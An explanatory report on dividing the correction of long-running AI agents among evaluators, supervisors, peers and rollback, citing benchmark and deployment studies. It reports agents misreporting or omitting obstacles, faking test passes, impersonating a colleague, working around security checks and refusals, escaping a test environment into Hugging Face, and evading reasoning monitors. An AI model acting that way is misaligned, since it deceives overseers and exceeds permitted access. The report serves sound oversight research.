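# Dividing the correction of long-running AI agents among evaluators, supervisors, peers and rollback

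## What it means to correct an agent that runs for days

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search, run code, send messages, edit files and sometimes move money, as well as answer questions. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and automatic checks. A long-running agent pursues one task through many actions over hours, days or weeks, and makes lasting changes. Correcting it means finding its mistakes, stopping them, and repairing whatever they have already affected.

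A model that answers one question is fairly simple to correct, because someone can read the answer and discard it if it is wrong. An agent's mistakes can persist because its state does, and later steps build on earlier ones. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject by what the agent retains, not by whether it runs continuously. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a run from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. Those were the only two of its 98 actions that changed anything outside it, and they caused the damage. For the remaining 81 turns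 it reported that it was still waiting. After 22 minutes the run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

The same paper traces the mistakes in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs from a collection of question-answering tasks, the original fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. These runs were short (a median of 33 steps for one system and 9 for the other), not days long, and a language model annotated them without humans re-annotating any as a check. The gap probably matters at least as much in longer runs, but nobody has shown that with this method.

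Long-running agents can also produce more work than a person can read. Runs in one simulated vending business exceed 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Citing OpenAI's own figures, the Russian outlet iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agent use amounts to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or more than 45 hours of work, and that more than two thirds of researchers run at least four agents at once.

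How long agents can work is usually measured by their time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites figures from The Information on METR's update of 20 November 2026. According to those figures, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

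A time horizon measures how demanding a task is, not how long the agent stays switched on. Repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into an eighty-operation one, as Wang, Wen and colleagues point out, so a run may be long only because it went badly. A week-long horizon also doesn't mean that a model is as competent as an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met its standard for staff. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its employees found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result matters for correction because models increasingly check the work as well as do it.

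### Five steps and four roles

Correction has five steps. A person or system has to notice a mistake, decide whether and how to act, stop the agent or the part of its work that has gone wrong, repair what the mistake changed, and prevent a repeat by changing the instructions, permissions, memory or model that caused it.

The failed runs suggest that a mistake is hard to correct even after it is noticed. In 68 of the 95, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 19, an agent explicitly acknowledged the contrary evidence and carried on regardless. An agent, tool or checking program flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response in the whole sample fully removed the bad state. Typically the agent made a new plan and changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the same loop came back in another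 form.

Timing also matters, and an experiment by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) in *Agent System Operations* isolates its effect fairly well. They built 32 small tasks in areas such as order processing and incident recovery, ran each three times, and planted a fault in 72 of the 96 runs. For example, an agent might select the wrong customer's order. Every update left a permanent audit record, so a later fix could restore the right order status but could not erase the record of the wrongful change. A run passed only if the final result was correct and the agent had done nothing unsafe along the way.

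With no intervention, 25% of runs passed. When repair began only after a final evaluator reported failure, the end result was correct in 99% of runs, but the share of safe runs stayed at 50%, so the pass rate was also 50%. Adding a detector that interrupted the run on a high-confidence anomaly raised the pass rate to 85.4%. Telling the agent which step caused the problem brought it to 87.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

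The detector caught all 72 planted faults and never stopped correct work on the 24 clean runs. A live system is unlikely to do as well, because its faults do not come from a list the experimenters wrote. The finding that late repair leaves irreversible harm in place does not depend on a perfect detector, and it is the better reason to keep stopping separate from repairing.

A corrective role is a defined job in finding, stopping or repairing an agent's mistakes. There are four usual candidates. An evaluator judges submitted work against a standard and returns a verdict. A supervisor watches a run in progress and has authority to pause, redirect or stop it. A peer is another agent in the same system, with its own task and no authority over the agent it checks. Rollback restores the agent, its memory or the systems it changed to an earlier state, or cancels out the effects of its actions. Although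 rollback is more of a mechanism, it counts as a role because someone has to keep the saved states (checkpoints) and be able to use them.

| Role | Notice | Decide | Stop | Repair | Prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | In work the agent hands in | Yes, by verdict | Only if rejection blocks the work | No | Only if someone acts on the verdicts |
| Supervisor | During the run | Yes | Yes | In part, by redirecting the agent | For the rest of that run |
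| Peer | Where its own task meets the mistake | No, it can only object | No | No | No |
| Rollback | No | No | No | Yes | No |

None of the four means of correction (evaluators, supervisors, peers and rollback) is fully responsible for preventing a repeat failure. This gap matters because Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that in 56 of their 95 runs, the fault lay in a plan, task brief or stopping rule that the agent would have followed again after being restored.

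### Five kinds of failure

Whether a role can catch a mistake depends on where the mistake is visible. Suppose a wholesaler has an agent reconcile its invoices for a month. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the bank record, posts adjustments to the ledger, writes to suppliers about discrepancies, and can pay up to €5,000 at a time without a signature. It also keeps a file of notes on each supplier. The wholesaler's financial controller reads a one-page summary every Friday.

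On the sixth day, the agent reports that it has reconciled all 140 invoices from the freight carriers. It matched 121 and booked the other 19 as timing differences without looking into them. If nothing flags this wrong result, it becomes a silent miss. An agent can finish far more tasks than it gets right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives figures from 1,750 trajectories, each the full sequence of an agent's observations, reasoning and actions in one run. One of the four models tested submitted work in every trial and solved the task in 44% of them. Newer models do not clearly report more candidly. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

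An agent can cause harm with a single action without making any false report. Suppose a forged email gives new bank details for a supplier, and the agent pays €4,800 into the wrong account. Everything else it does that month may be in order. By Friday the money has gone, and the firm can only take a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets one it cannot erase. In this case, it claims the money back from the bank. The failures that remained in the planted-fault experiment were of this kind, because the irreversible step was complete before the next monitoring point.

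Now suppose an invoice for €18,000 arrives and the agent pays it in four instalments of €4,500. Each payment is within the agent's limit, so a check that looks at one payment at a time will pass all four, even though together they add up to something nobody approved. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe a similar medical case, in which a patient asks an agent to move an appointment but to keep the old one until it has confirmed a new slot. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no new slot, although every call to the booking system returns a success code.

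Corrupted memory or data causes harm more slowly. On day three the agent mistakes a one-off 5% discount for a standing arrangement and records it in its notes. For the rest of the month it underpays that supplier by 5%, and each underpayment matches the notes. Correcting one payment doesn't correct the notes, so the next payment will also be wrong. This pattern seems to be common, since in 74 of the 95 failed runs the agents kept a wrong piece of state and used it again.

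In the last kind, the agent faithfully pursues a badly stated goal. The controller's instruction was to have no unmatched items by the 31st, so the agent clears them by writing off every remaining difference to a sundry-expenses account. She wanted to know why the invoices did not match, but the agent's work would pass any check against her written instruction. Wang, Wen and colleagues traced only 4 of their 95 failures to a defective brief, probably because benchmark questions are worded more carefully than office instructions. In a further 10 runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task, and the team worked on the wrong question.

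The kinds overlap. The false discount will also make the month-end report wrong, and an evaluator might catch it there, four weeks late.

### Roles, holders and an agent that accepts correction

A role is distinct from its holder, the person, organisation, model or program that fills it. The controller who reads the Friday summary holds the evaluator's role. If she can also watch the agent at work and suspend its bank access, she is its supervisor too. One model could also hold two roles by reconciling the invoices and then, under a different prompt, grading the reconciliation. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for testing agents in company workflows, combines several steps in one job by giving a single "oversight actor" the power to approve, clarify, correct, reject or escalate.

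A title is a poor guide to what its holder does. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of agents that evaluate, defines its field by what the evaluator checks, what result it produces and where somebody uses that result. A role name, an extra model call or a vote is not enough to qualify. Jarmak similarly points out that when a reviewer has only advisory authority, an action can go ahead even after the reviewer records a rejection. If the controller's objections go to an inbox that neither the agent nor the payment system checks, the firm has someone to notice problems and decide what should happen, but nobody to stop the action.

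Each of these roles also depends on the agent not resisting correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a corrective intervention, including attempts to shut it down or change its goals. They treat securing this cooperation as a problem to solve because an agent pursuing almost any goal has a default reason to resist, since it will achieve less of that goal if someone stops or alters it.

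An agent that resisted correction could give an evaluator doctored work, bypass a supervisor's stop, mislead its peers or delete the checkpoints that rollback needs. Most of the failures in the runs above look like agents ignoring evidence, and few look like resistance. But OpenAI also reports, again as quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. This test result doesn't show that agents hide things from their controllers in practice, but it does mean that operators cannot assume an agent will cooperate when they count their safeguards.

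### The open question

How many separate corrective roles does a deployment need before another would catch or repair too few additional mistakes to justify the money, delay and false alarms it adds, and which of those roles must have different holders? The definitions answer only a small part of this. An evaluator alone leaves nobody to undo the €4,800 payment, and rollback alone never starts because nothing triggers it. The rest depends on measurement, especially of how much the roles overlap in the mistakes they miss. Three evaluators who all read the Friday summary have a shared blind spot, a class of mistakes that they all miss for the same reason. If the summary lists only totals, a fourth evaluator who reads it will miss the split payments too.

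## Evaluators: judging work against a standard

An evaluator first agrees with the agent, or with whoever set the task, on what will count as done. It then tests the work and returns a verdict. If it rejects the work, the agent may repair it and submit it again. For the wholesaler's freight invoices, "done" might mean that every reconciled invoice has a purchase order and a bank payment for the same amount, and that every timing difference has a date by which it should clear. An evaluator that could read the bank records would find the 19 invoices the agent never looked into, which the controller, who sees only a summary, would miss.

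Jarmak distinguishes two ways such a check can fail. It may not have run properly on the right piece of work, or its standard may not separate good work from bad. If the program crashes halfway or tests yesterday's copy of the ledger, its verdict is worthless however good the standard is. She proposes tying each verdict to the exact version of the work, the checker and the environment, and treating repaired work as a new submission that needs its own verdict. An inadequate standard is harder to fix, because whoever writes it has to anticipate the mistakes.

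### A harness with a built-in evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an employee's account of running this whole loop. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* identifies him as Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs. He wanted Claude to build complete applications over several hours without help. Earlier harnesses had produced applications that looked impressive but broke when people used them. Asking the agent to grade itself did not help much, because agents confidently praised work that a person could see was mediocre.

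Rajasekaran therefore divided the job among three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator wrote the software one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and an evaluator tested each sprint. He kept technical detail out of the planner's specification because a mistake there would carry into everything built on it.

That left the specification too vague to test against, so the generator and evaluator negotiated a contract before each sprint. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, the evaluator reviewed the proposal, and they exchanged files until they agreed. One contract, for the level editor in a program for making video games, had 27 criteria. When the generator finished a sprint, the evaluator opened the running application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and checked the server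 and the database. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each had a minimum score, so that good visual design could not make up for a broken feature. If any grade fell below its minimum, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed list of faults.

Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent on the same one-sentence request for a game maker. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games did not respond to the player because the agent had not properly connected the characters to the code that ran the game. The harness produced a game he could play, though it contained a wall he couldn't jump over. The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

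This is case evidence from one engineer, who wrote the criteria, tuned the evaluator to his own taste and judged the results. The comparison also can't isolate the evaluator's contribution, because the planner had already expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints, far more than the single agent attempted.

Rajasekaran's account of the evaluator's early failures is probably more useful than the comparison. At first the evaluator would find a real problem, decide it was no big deal, and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed faults in unusual cases. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable to him. Even then, bugs survived in deeply nested features that the evaluator hadn't tested thoroughly. He still found it much easier to make a separate evaluator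 sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

Tuning an evaluator this way requires enough bad work to tune it on. Jarmak gives an example in which two graders agree on 90 of 100 items: they both pass 85, both fail 5, and split on the other 10. That is only 8 points above the 82% agreement expected if each grader passed 90% of items at random. If only 2% of the work is defective, a random sample of 100 items contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A useful test set must therefore include far more faulty work than the evaluator would normally see.

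The standard can also change the work before the evaluator judges it. In earlier web design experiments, Rajasekaran gave the same criteria to both agents. Even the first drafts were better than those from an agent without criteria. The words "museum quality" in the criteria also made the designs look more alike.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, he dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the application only after the generator had built all of it. He concluded that the evaluator was unnecessary overhead for tasks the newer model already did reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline. After a round of repairs, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

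An evaluator's value depends on how hard the task is relative to what the model can do, so the same check may stop being worth running after an upgrade. Rajasekaran does not say how an operator could tell in advance when this will happen. An impression that the new model rarely fails is weak evidence, because the evaluator was there to find mistakes that would otherwise go unreported.

### What happens when nobody checks

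*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures how often coding agents make such mistakes and what follows from them. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request asks for a change that the project's developers once made, with instructions that a model wrote from the tests the developers added. The agent starts each request in a fresh conversation, on whatever code it left after the previous one, and submits when it believes it has finished. The developers' tests, which the agent never sees, then grade the code. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the code passed.

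Ten models attempted every chain eight times. On average, their final code passed every hidden test in 51% of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best at 66.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 worst at 39.2%. The average falls to 39% under a stricter count, which requires every request to pass at its own step and no passing test to fail later.

Agents completed about 95% of requests when all the code a request built on had passed its tests, and it made little difference whether the agent or the original developers had written that code. In the unchecked chains, agents completed only 66–84%. Much of the difference comes from old failures, because a request there counts as complete only if the agent also fixes any tests that earlier requests left failing. New failures appeared at 8.6% of requests, and another 18.3% had no new failure but still carried an old one.

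An agent that fails only 5% of requests has a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row. A mistake also makes later ones more likely, since a request to work on broken code fails about twice as often as one to work on clean code.

Part of that doubling might occur because difficult requests come in clusters. To check, Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests on the developers' correct code. GPT-6 Astra failed 13.5% of requests on the correct code and 28.5% when building on its own uncorrected mistake. The rates were 5.6% and 25% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and 13.1% and 21.8% for Claude Fable 5, whose difference is small enough to be chance. Broken code therefore seems to cause further failures, but the size of the effect varies between models.

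The agents had submitted all of this failed work as complete. In about three quarters of the failures, the new request's own tests failed, which Cuadron and Gupta call a silent miss. In the rest, the agent had only broken something that worked before. The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but passing those tests was very weak evidence that the work was correct. Submissions that followed a passing run failed 8.3% of the time, against 8.6% for all submissions. An agent that has misunderstood a request tends to test for what it thought the request was. In at least 43 of 300 sampled misses, the agent ignored a failing test in its own output that later failed in the hidden grader too. Without outside help, only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

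An evaluator also has to retest old work. In 38.5% of the chains that went wrong, the first failure was in something that had worked before, while every test of the new request passed. In one chain, request 8 added three decorators, which are labels a programmer attaches to a function, in this case to turn it into a command. Request 9 was to make them work in combination. GPT-5.6, which had no memory of request 8, saw in the project's history that the decorators were new and concluded that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned them so that two of the three no longer worked alone. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 kept failing for the rest of the chain.

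BOBA-Bench covers only Python, many of its projects are small, and by one measure the longest run of requests that build on one another is typically six out of 20. Models wrote and audited the instructions, and no human has reviewed them yet. When a model judge re-examined 1,733 of the 4,787 failed requests, it attributed 795 to tests that were stricter than the instructions or conflicted with them, although another model or attempt had passed nearly all of the failed requests. Three of the Claude models could reproduce 14–19% of sampled code changes almost word for word, but they did not do measurably better on the projects they had memorised. These limits make the exact 51% figure less certain, but they matter less for the comparison between broken and clean code, which uses the same requests and tests on both sides.

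### What a rejection can repair

Cuadron and Gupta then tried telling the agent, after each failed request except the last, that outside verification had failed, but not what was wrong. The agent got one chance to repair the work in a fresh conversation. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The table gives results for single attempts at the same 280 chains.

| Model | Chains completed, no verdict | Chains completed, with the message | Chains in which a working test broke, no verdict | Chains in which a working test broke, with the message |
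|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Average of all ten | 50.6% | 59.4% | 35.4% | 40.8% |

GLM-5.3 improved by 22 points, while the three OpenAI models improved by 1 to 4, which could be chance. Every model also broke passing tests in more chains than before, because the agent making the repair no longer had the conversation in which it wrote the code and had to work out again what it was fixing. The verdicts came from the hidden tests, so they were about as reliable as verdicts can be. A real evaluator that reported only "failed" and allowed one repair would probably achieve less.

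In these fresh-conversation runs, Cuadron and Gupta have complete comparisons for two models, and both repaired more failures when the message named the failing tests than when the bare message was repeated. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failures in one round with the tests named, 16.8% in one round with the bare message, and 28.8% in four rounds with the bare message. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 37.1%, 12.6% and 14.4%. However, about 12% of the repair rounds that named the tests broke something that worked, compared with 5–7% for the bare message. So if the wholesaler's evaluator rejects the freight reconciliation, it should list the 19 unmatched invoices and recheck the other 121 after the repair.

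Evaluators also reject good work. Cuadron and Gupta tested the effect of these false alarms by rejecting correct submissions at random. In one set of runs, where the agent kept a single conversation through the whole chain, GPT-5.6 completed 60% of chains with perfect verdicts and 44% with no verdicts. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions reduced the completion rate from 60% to 58%, and rejecting half of them reduced it to 47%. The agent usually changed something in response to a false alarm, but the work still passed about 98% of the time.

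False alarms did more damage when the agent started each repair in a fresh conversation. At one false alarm per ten correct submissions, 3.5% to 11.4% of the needless repairs broke a working test, depending on the model. With false alarms on half of its correct submissions, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67% of chains, compared with 69% with no evaluator, and broke working tests in 44% of chains instead of 20%. Not all models have finished these runs, but the results so far suggest that occasional false alarms are acceptable if the agent remembers its work, and that the evaluator should be more careful if the agent doesn't.

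### Models as evaluators

Few operators have a hidden set of correct tests, and many would use a second model to review the first one's work. Cuadron and Gupta also tested this approach. For each of ten models, they took 109 wrong implementations and paired each with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. All ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. A reviewer could write and run its own tests before accepting or rejecting the code.

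Overall, the ten reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of the wrong implementations and 58% of the correct ones, so its verdict carried almost no information about whether the code was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, but it still accepted 77% of the wrong code and rejected 7.8% of the correct code. Nearly all reviewers ran their own tests, but this made almost no difference to their accuracy.

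The result for Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, looks worse in ordinary use, where most work is correct. Agents in the unchecked chains produced about 86 new failures per 1,000 requests. If its accuracy were the same on those requests, Claude Opus 5.5 would catch about 20 of the failures and also reject 71 correct submissions, so fewer than one in four of its rejections would be right.

Rajasekaran's evaluator, which did catch real faults, had a different job from the reviewers in BOBA-Bench. It had a contract with explicit criteria, several rounds of tuning, and a running program to click through. Many of the faults he describes were whole features that did not work. In BOBA-Bench, the code's author had already judged the wrong code to be acceptable, so the sample leaves out any mistake that the author noticed and fixed. The reviewers also had no special tuning. A model may therefore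 be decent at judging whether an application does what a detailed checklist asks, but poor at judging whether a plausible piece of code contains a subtle error. Neither study tests that explanation directly.

A model can also be biased when it reviews its own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a model judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. The strict reviewers in BOBA-Bench showed strong self-preference, each accepting 68–82% of its own wrong code but 37–52% of other models' wrong code. They were also less likely to reject their own correct code, so they were more lenient with their own work, not more accurate. Among the lenient reviewers, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. Four of the ten reviewers showed no clear difference.

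A strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that adjust for quality for this reason. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead holds the answer fixed, comparing how a judge ranks its own answer to a medical question with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the outsiders did, and judges favoured answers from other models in their own family by about as much. Having one version of Claude or GPT review another may therefore not remove the bias.

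In that study, removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the bias, and earlier work had found the bias even with fully objective rubrics, so changing the rubric probably won't control it effectively. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, though one might have expected an increase, so hiding names offers little protection.

Judges may favor their own outputs because of how the text is written, whether or not they know who wrote it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), this bias was stronger when a judge guessed that an output was its own. Familiar wording did not fully explain the bias, because some remained when outputs were equally predictable to the judge. The bias also grew with output length on a medical and a coding benchmark, perhaps because long outputs are harder to evaluate. Long-running agents produce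 many long outputs, so the bias may be worse when judges evaluate their work, though these benchmarks do not test that.

Repeated self-correction may not help either. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier work in which a model revised its own text over several rounds. The text became more fluent, and the model's preference for it grew.

Operators can easily miss this bias when they test an evaluator. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models monitoring actions for correctness or harm were more lenient towards actions they had taken themselves. The effect often disappeared when another model had produced the action and the prompt merely presented it as the monitor's own. A company could therefore test a monitor on other models' work, get a good result, and then have it monitor its own work, where it does worse. The test set has to include work by the agent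 that the evaluator will judge.

A reviewer from another model family should reduce self-preference, although different companies' models also tend to make the same mistakes. The BOBA-Bench results support using a test that doesn't depend on a model's opinion wherever someone can write one. For the freight invoices, a short program that compares three amounts would be a better evaluator than any of the ten reviewers.

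### What an evaluator cannot check

An evaluator can only apply the standard it has, and people leave much of what they want unwritten, which is why the write-offs to sundry expenses would pass. Examples can convey some of what is missing. Rajasekaran used scored examples to bring the evaluator's judgments closer to his own, but he still sometimes preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one. The obstacle with the music program was simpler. Claude cannot hear, so it could not judge how the music sounded.

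Finished work also gives little evidence of how the agent produced it. While building the benchmark, Cuadron and Gupta let GPT-5.6 repair software environments that had failed an automatic acceptance test. They later audited the repaired environments and found that some only faked meeting the requirements, for example with code that rewrote a passing result as a failure because the test expected a failure. The acceptance test had been running inside the environment it was supposed to certify. They discarded all 32 flagged environments and moved the grader to a separate container, which receives only the code's version history. This prevents that kind of tampering, but a grader that receives only the final code still can't detect whether the agent read files it should not have read.

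Side effects can fall outside the test as well. In one BOBA-Bench chain, Claude Fable 5 had to add a single function to a small project. It noticed two old tests failing elsewhere and altered the code they covered to fix the failures, unaware that an earlier request had deliberately changed that behaviour. The new function worked, and the benchmark caught the damage only because it reran the tests from earlier requests. It can't detect damage to behaviour that no test covers. Similarly, a check on the wholesaler's ledger wouldn't show what the agent wrote to suppliers.

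Finally, an evaluator acts only after the agent submits work, and by then the agent may already have done something unsafe, as in the planted-fault experiment. Smaller batches shorten the delay, which is one advantage of checking each sprint instead of checking once at the end. But if the agent pays €4,800 into a forged account in the first minute of a batch, the money leaves before the evaluator has anything to judge.

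## Software supervisors that watch a run and can stop it

A software supervisor reads the invoice agent's log while the agent is still working, so it has a chance to stop the €4,800 payment. An evaluator sees the work only after the money has left the account. The supervisor's chance of stopping the payment depends on how soon it reads the log entry about it, and on whether it can hold the agent back or only advise it.

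### From the log to an intervention

A supervisor can read some or all of a run's log, which usually holds the user's messages, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, compares monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. OpenAI's live monitors see both. In the freight reconciliation, the actions would show that the agent booked 19 invoices as timing differences without opening them. The reasoning might show whether it overlooked them or chose not to open them.

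Some supervisors check an action before it runs. In Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a second model reviews certain commands, blocks any it classifies as unsafe, and instructs the agent not to try anything similar. Others review actions afterwards, while the agent keeps working. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that reviews the log of the company's coding agents at fixed intervals.

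Another language model usually judges the run, using a description of what counts as misbehaviour. Wink's model checks whether the agent is ignoring instructions, making changes nobody requested, getting stuck in loops or repeatedly misusing a tool. When it finds one of these problems, Wink inserts a few lines of advice into the agent's conversation, hidden from the programmer. This is the mildest form of supervision, since Wink never pauses or blocks anything.

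OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the reasoning and actions of customers' agents and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action before the agent continues. For software that uses the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

### One payment or the whole run

Take the €18,000 invoice that the agent pays in four instalments, and suppose it first tries to pay the full amount.

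| Step | Judged alone | Judged with the steps before it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to pay €18,000; the bank refuses without a signature | The limit worked | Nothing wrong yet |
| Pays €4,500 | Within the €5,000 limit | Could be a deposit |
| Pays €4,500 | Within the limit | €9,000 on one invoice, unsigned |
| Pays €4,500 | Within the limit | €13,500, and the agent seems to be paying the refused sum in parts |
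| Pays €4,500 | Within the limit | The full €18,000 that the bank refused |

A supervisor that reads the run so far has reason to object at the second payment. If it reads each payment before the bank receives it, it can stop the second one, so €4,500 leaves without approval instead of €18,000. If it reads the log only every five steps, as Wink did in one experiment, it may not notice the pattern until all €18,000 has left.

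A short program that totals the payments on each invoice would catch this case with less computation. But suppose the agent copies a supplier's new bank details from a forged email into its notes on Monday, then pays a genuine invoice to that account on Thursday. Simple rules would allow both steps, because the agent may keep notes, the payment is small enough, and the account matches the notes. Someone could write a rule to catch this too, but only after thinking of it. A model that reads the whole run might connect the two steps without such a rule, if Monday's step is still in its context on Thursday. Over a month, it would probably have to work from summaries, which could easily leave out one edited note.

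Checks on single actions are still useful because they can block an action before it does harm. But they rely on the agent accepting a refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting runs just after Auto-review had refused a command. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

### A long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI turned to monitoring whole runs after trouble with one of its own models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this model, which was meant for very long autonomous tasks and was in limited use inside the company. Earlier models would stop at a restriction and report back, but this one often kept trying. It uploaded something to a public GitHub project against OpenAI's wishes, and in another case it deliberately worked around a security check that had blocked it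 and openly said so. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught this behaviour, and the company suggests that tests meant for shorter tasks may miss it.

OpenAI paused access and added four safeguards. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, which its models had been bad at. It also built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the agent had done and where the monitor had intervened.

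OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention when it published its account several weeks later, in July 2026.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI evaluated its own system on a small set and published neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. The model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replay, so the runs before and after are not strictly comparable. The monitor is presumably one of the main ways OpenAI would notice a circumvention, so a few weeks without a known circumvention could mean that the agent behaved well or that the monitor missed one.

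The severity ratings are also debatable. In one of the misses, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on a machine. The command did no harm only because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments, but failed. Both were minor judging by the outcome, but an operator choosing a supervisor would also want to know what happens when such actions succeed.

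A supervisor can also stop only the runs it monitors. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI later wrote that, based on retrospective tests, the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented this. But according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its internal monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every run that used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation runs that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

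### What Wink changed in live use

Measurements from live use are hard to find. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 355 papers and found that controlled evaluations were common, but evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation was more limited. Wink is one of the exceptions. The kinds of misbehaviour it targets had appeared in about 29% of some 43,000 earlier runs at Meta. For 15 days, Meta switched Wink on for half of its live traffic and left it off for the other half.

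Agents recovered in 90.9% of the 5,194 runs where Wink intervened once, and in 79.1% of the 5,360 where it intervened more than once. A run counted as recovered if a language model, after reading the run up to the advice and the next 15 steps, judged that the agent had stopped the particular misbehaviour and was clearly making progress. Nanda and colleagues checked only tens of these verdicts by hand, and about 86% of the recoveries they checked were genuine.

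Those rates come only from runs in which Wink gave advice, so they can't show how many agents would have recovered without it. Some did recover on their own, before Wink's advice arrived. The comparisons between the two halves show much smaller effects. Failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session, and agents used 5.3% fewer tokens.

In a separate experiment, Wink checked every run for misbehaviour but gave advice on only some of them. It found misbehaviour in 18.6% of checks without advice and 15.1% with it, a relative drop of about a fifth. This is probably the fairest single estimate of Wink's effect, although the same detector was used to trigger the advice and to measure its effect. The statistical test treated about 8,000 checks as independent when they came from fewer than 1,500 runs, so the result is less certain than its tiny p-value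 implies.

None of these figures measures whether the finished code was right. Engineers might step in less often because they haven't noticed some of the mistakes. The figures also don't show whether an agent that recovered made the same mistake again in a later run.

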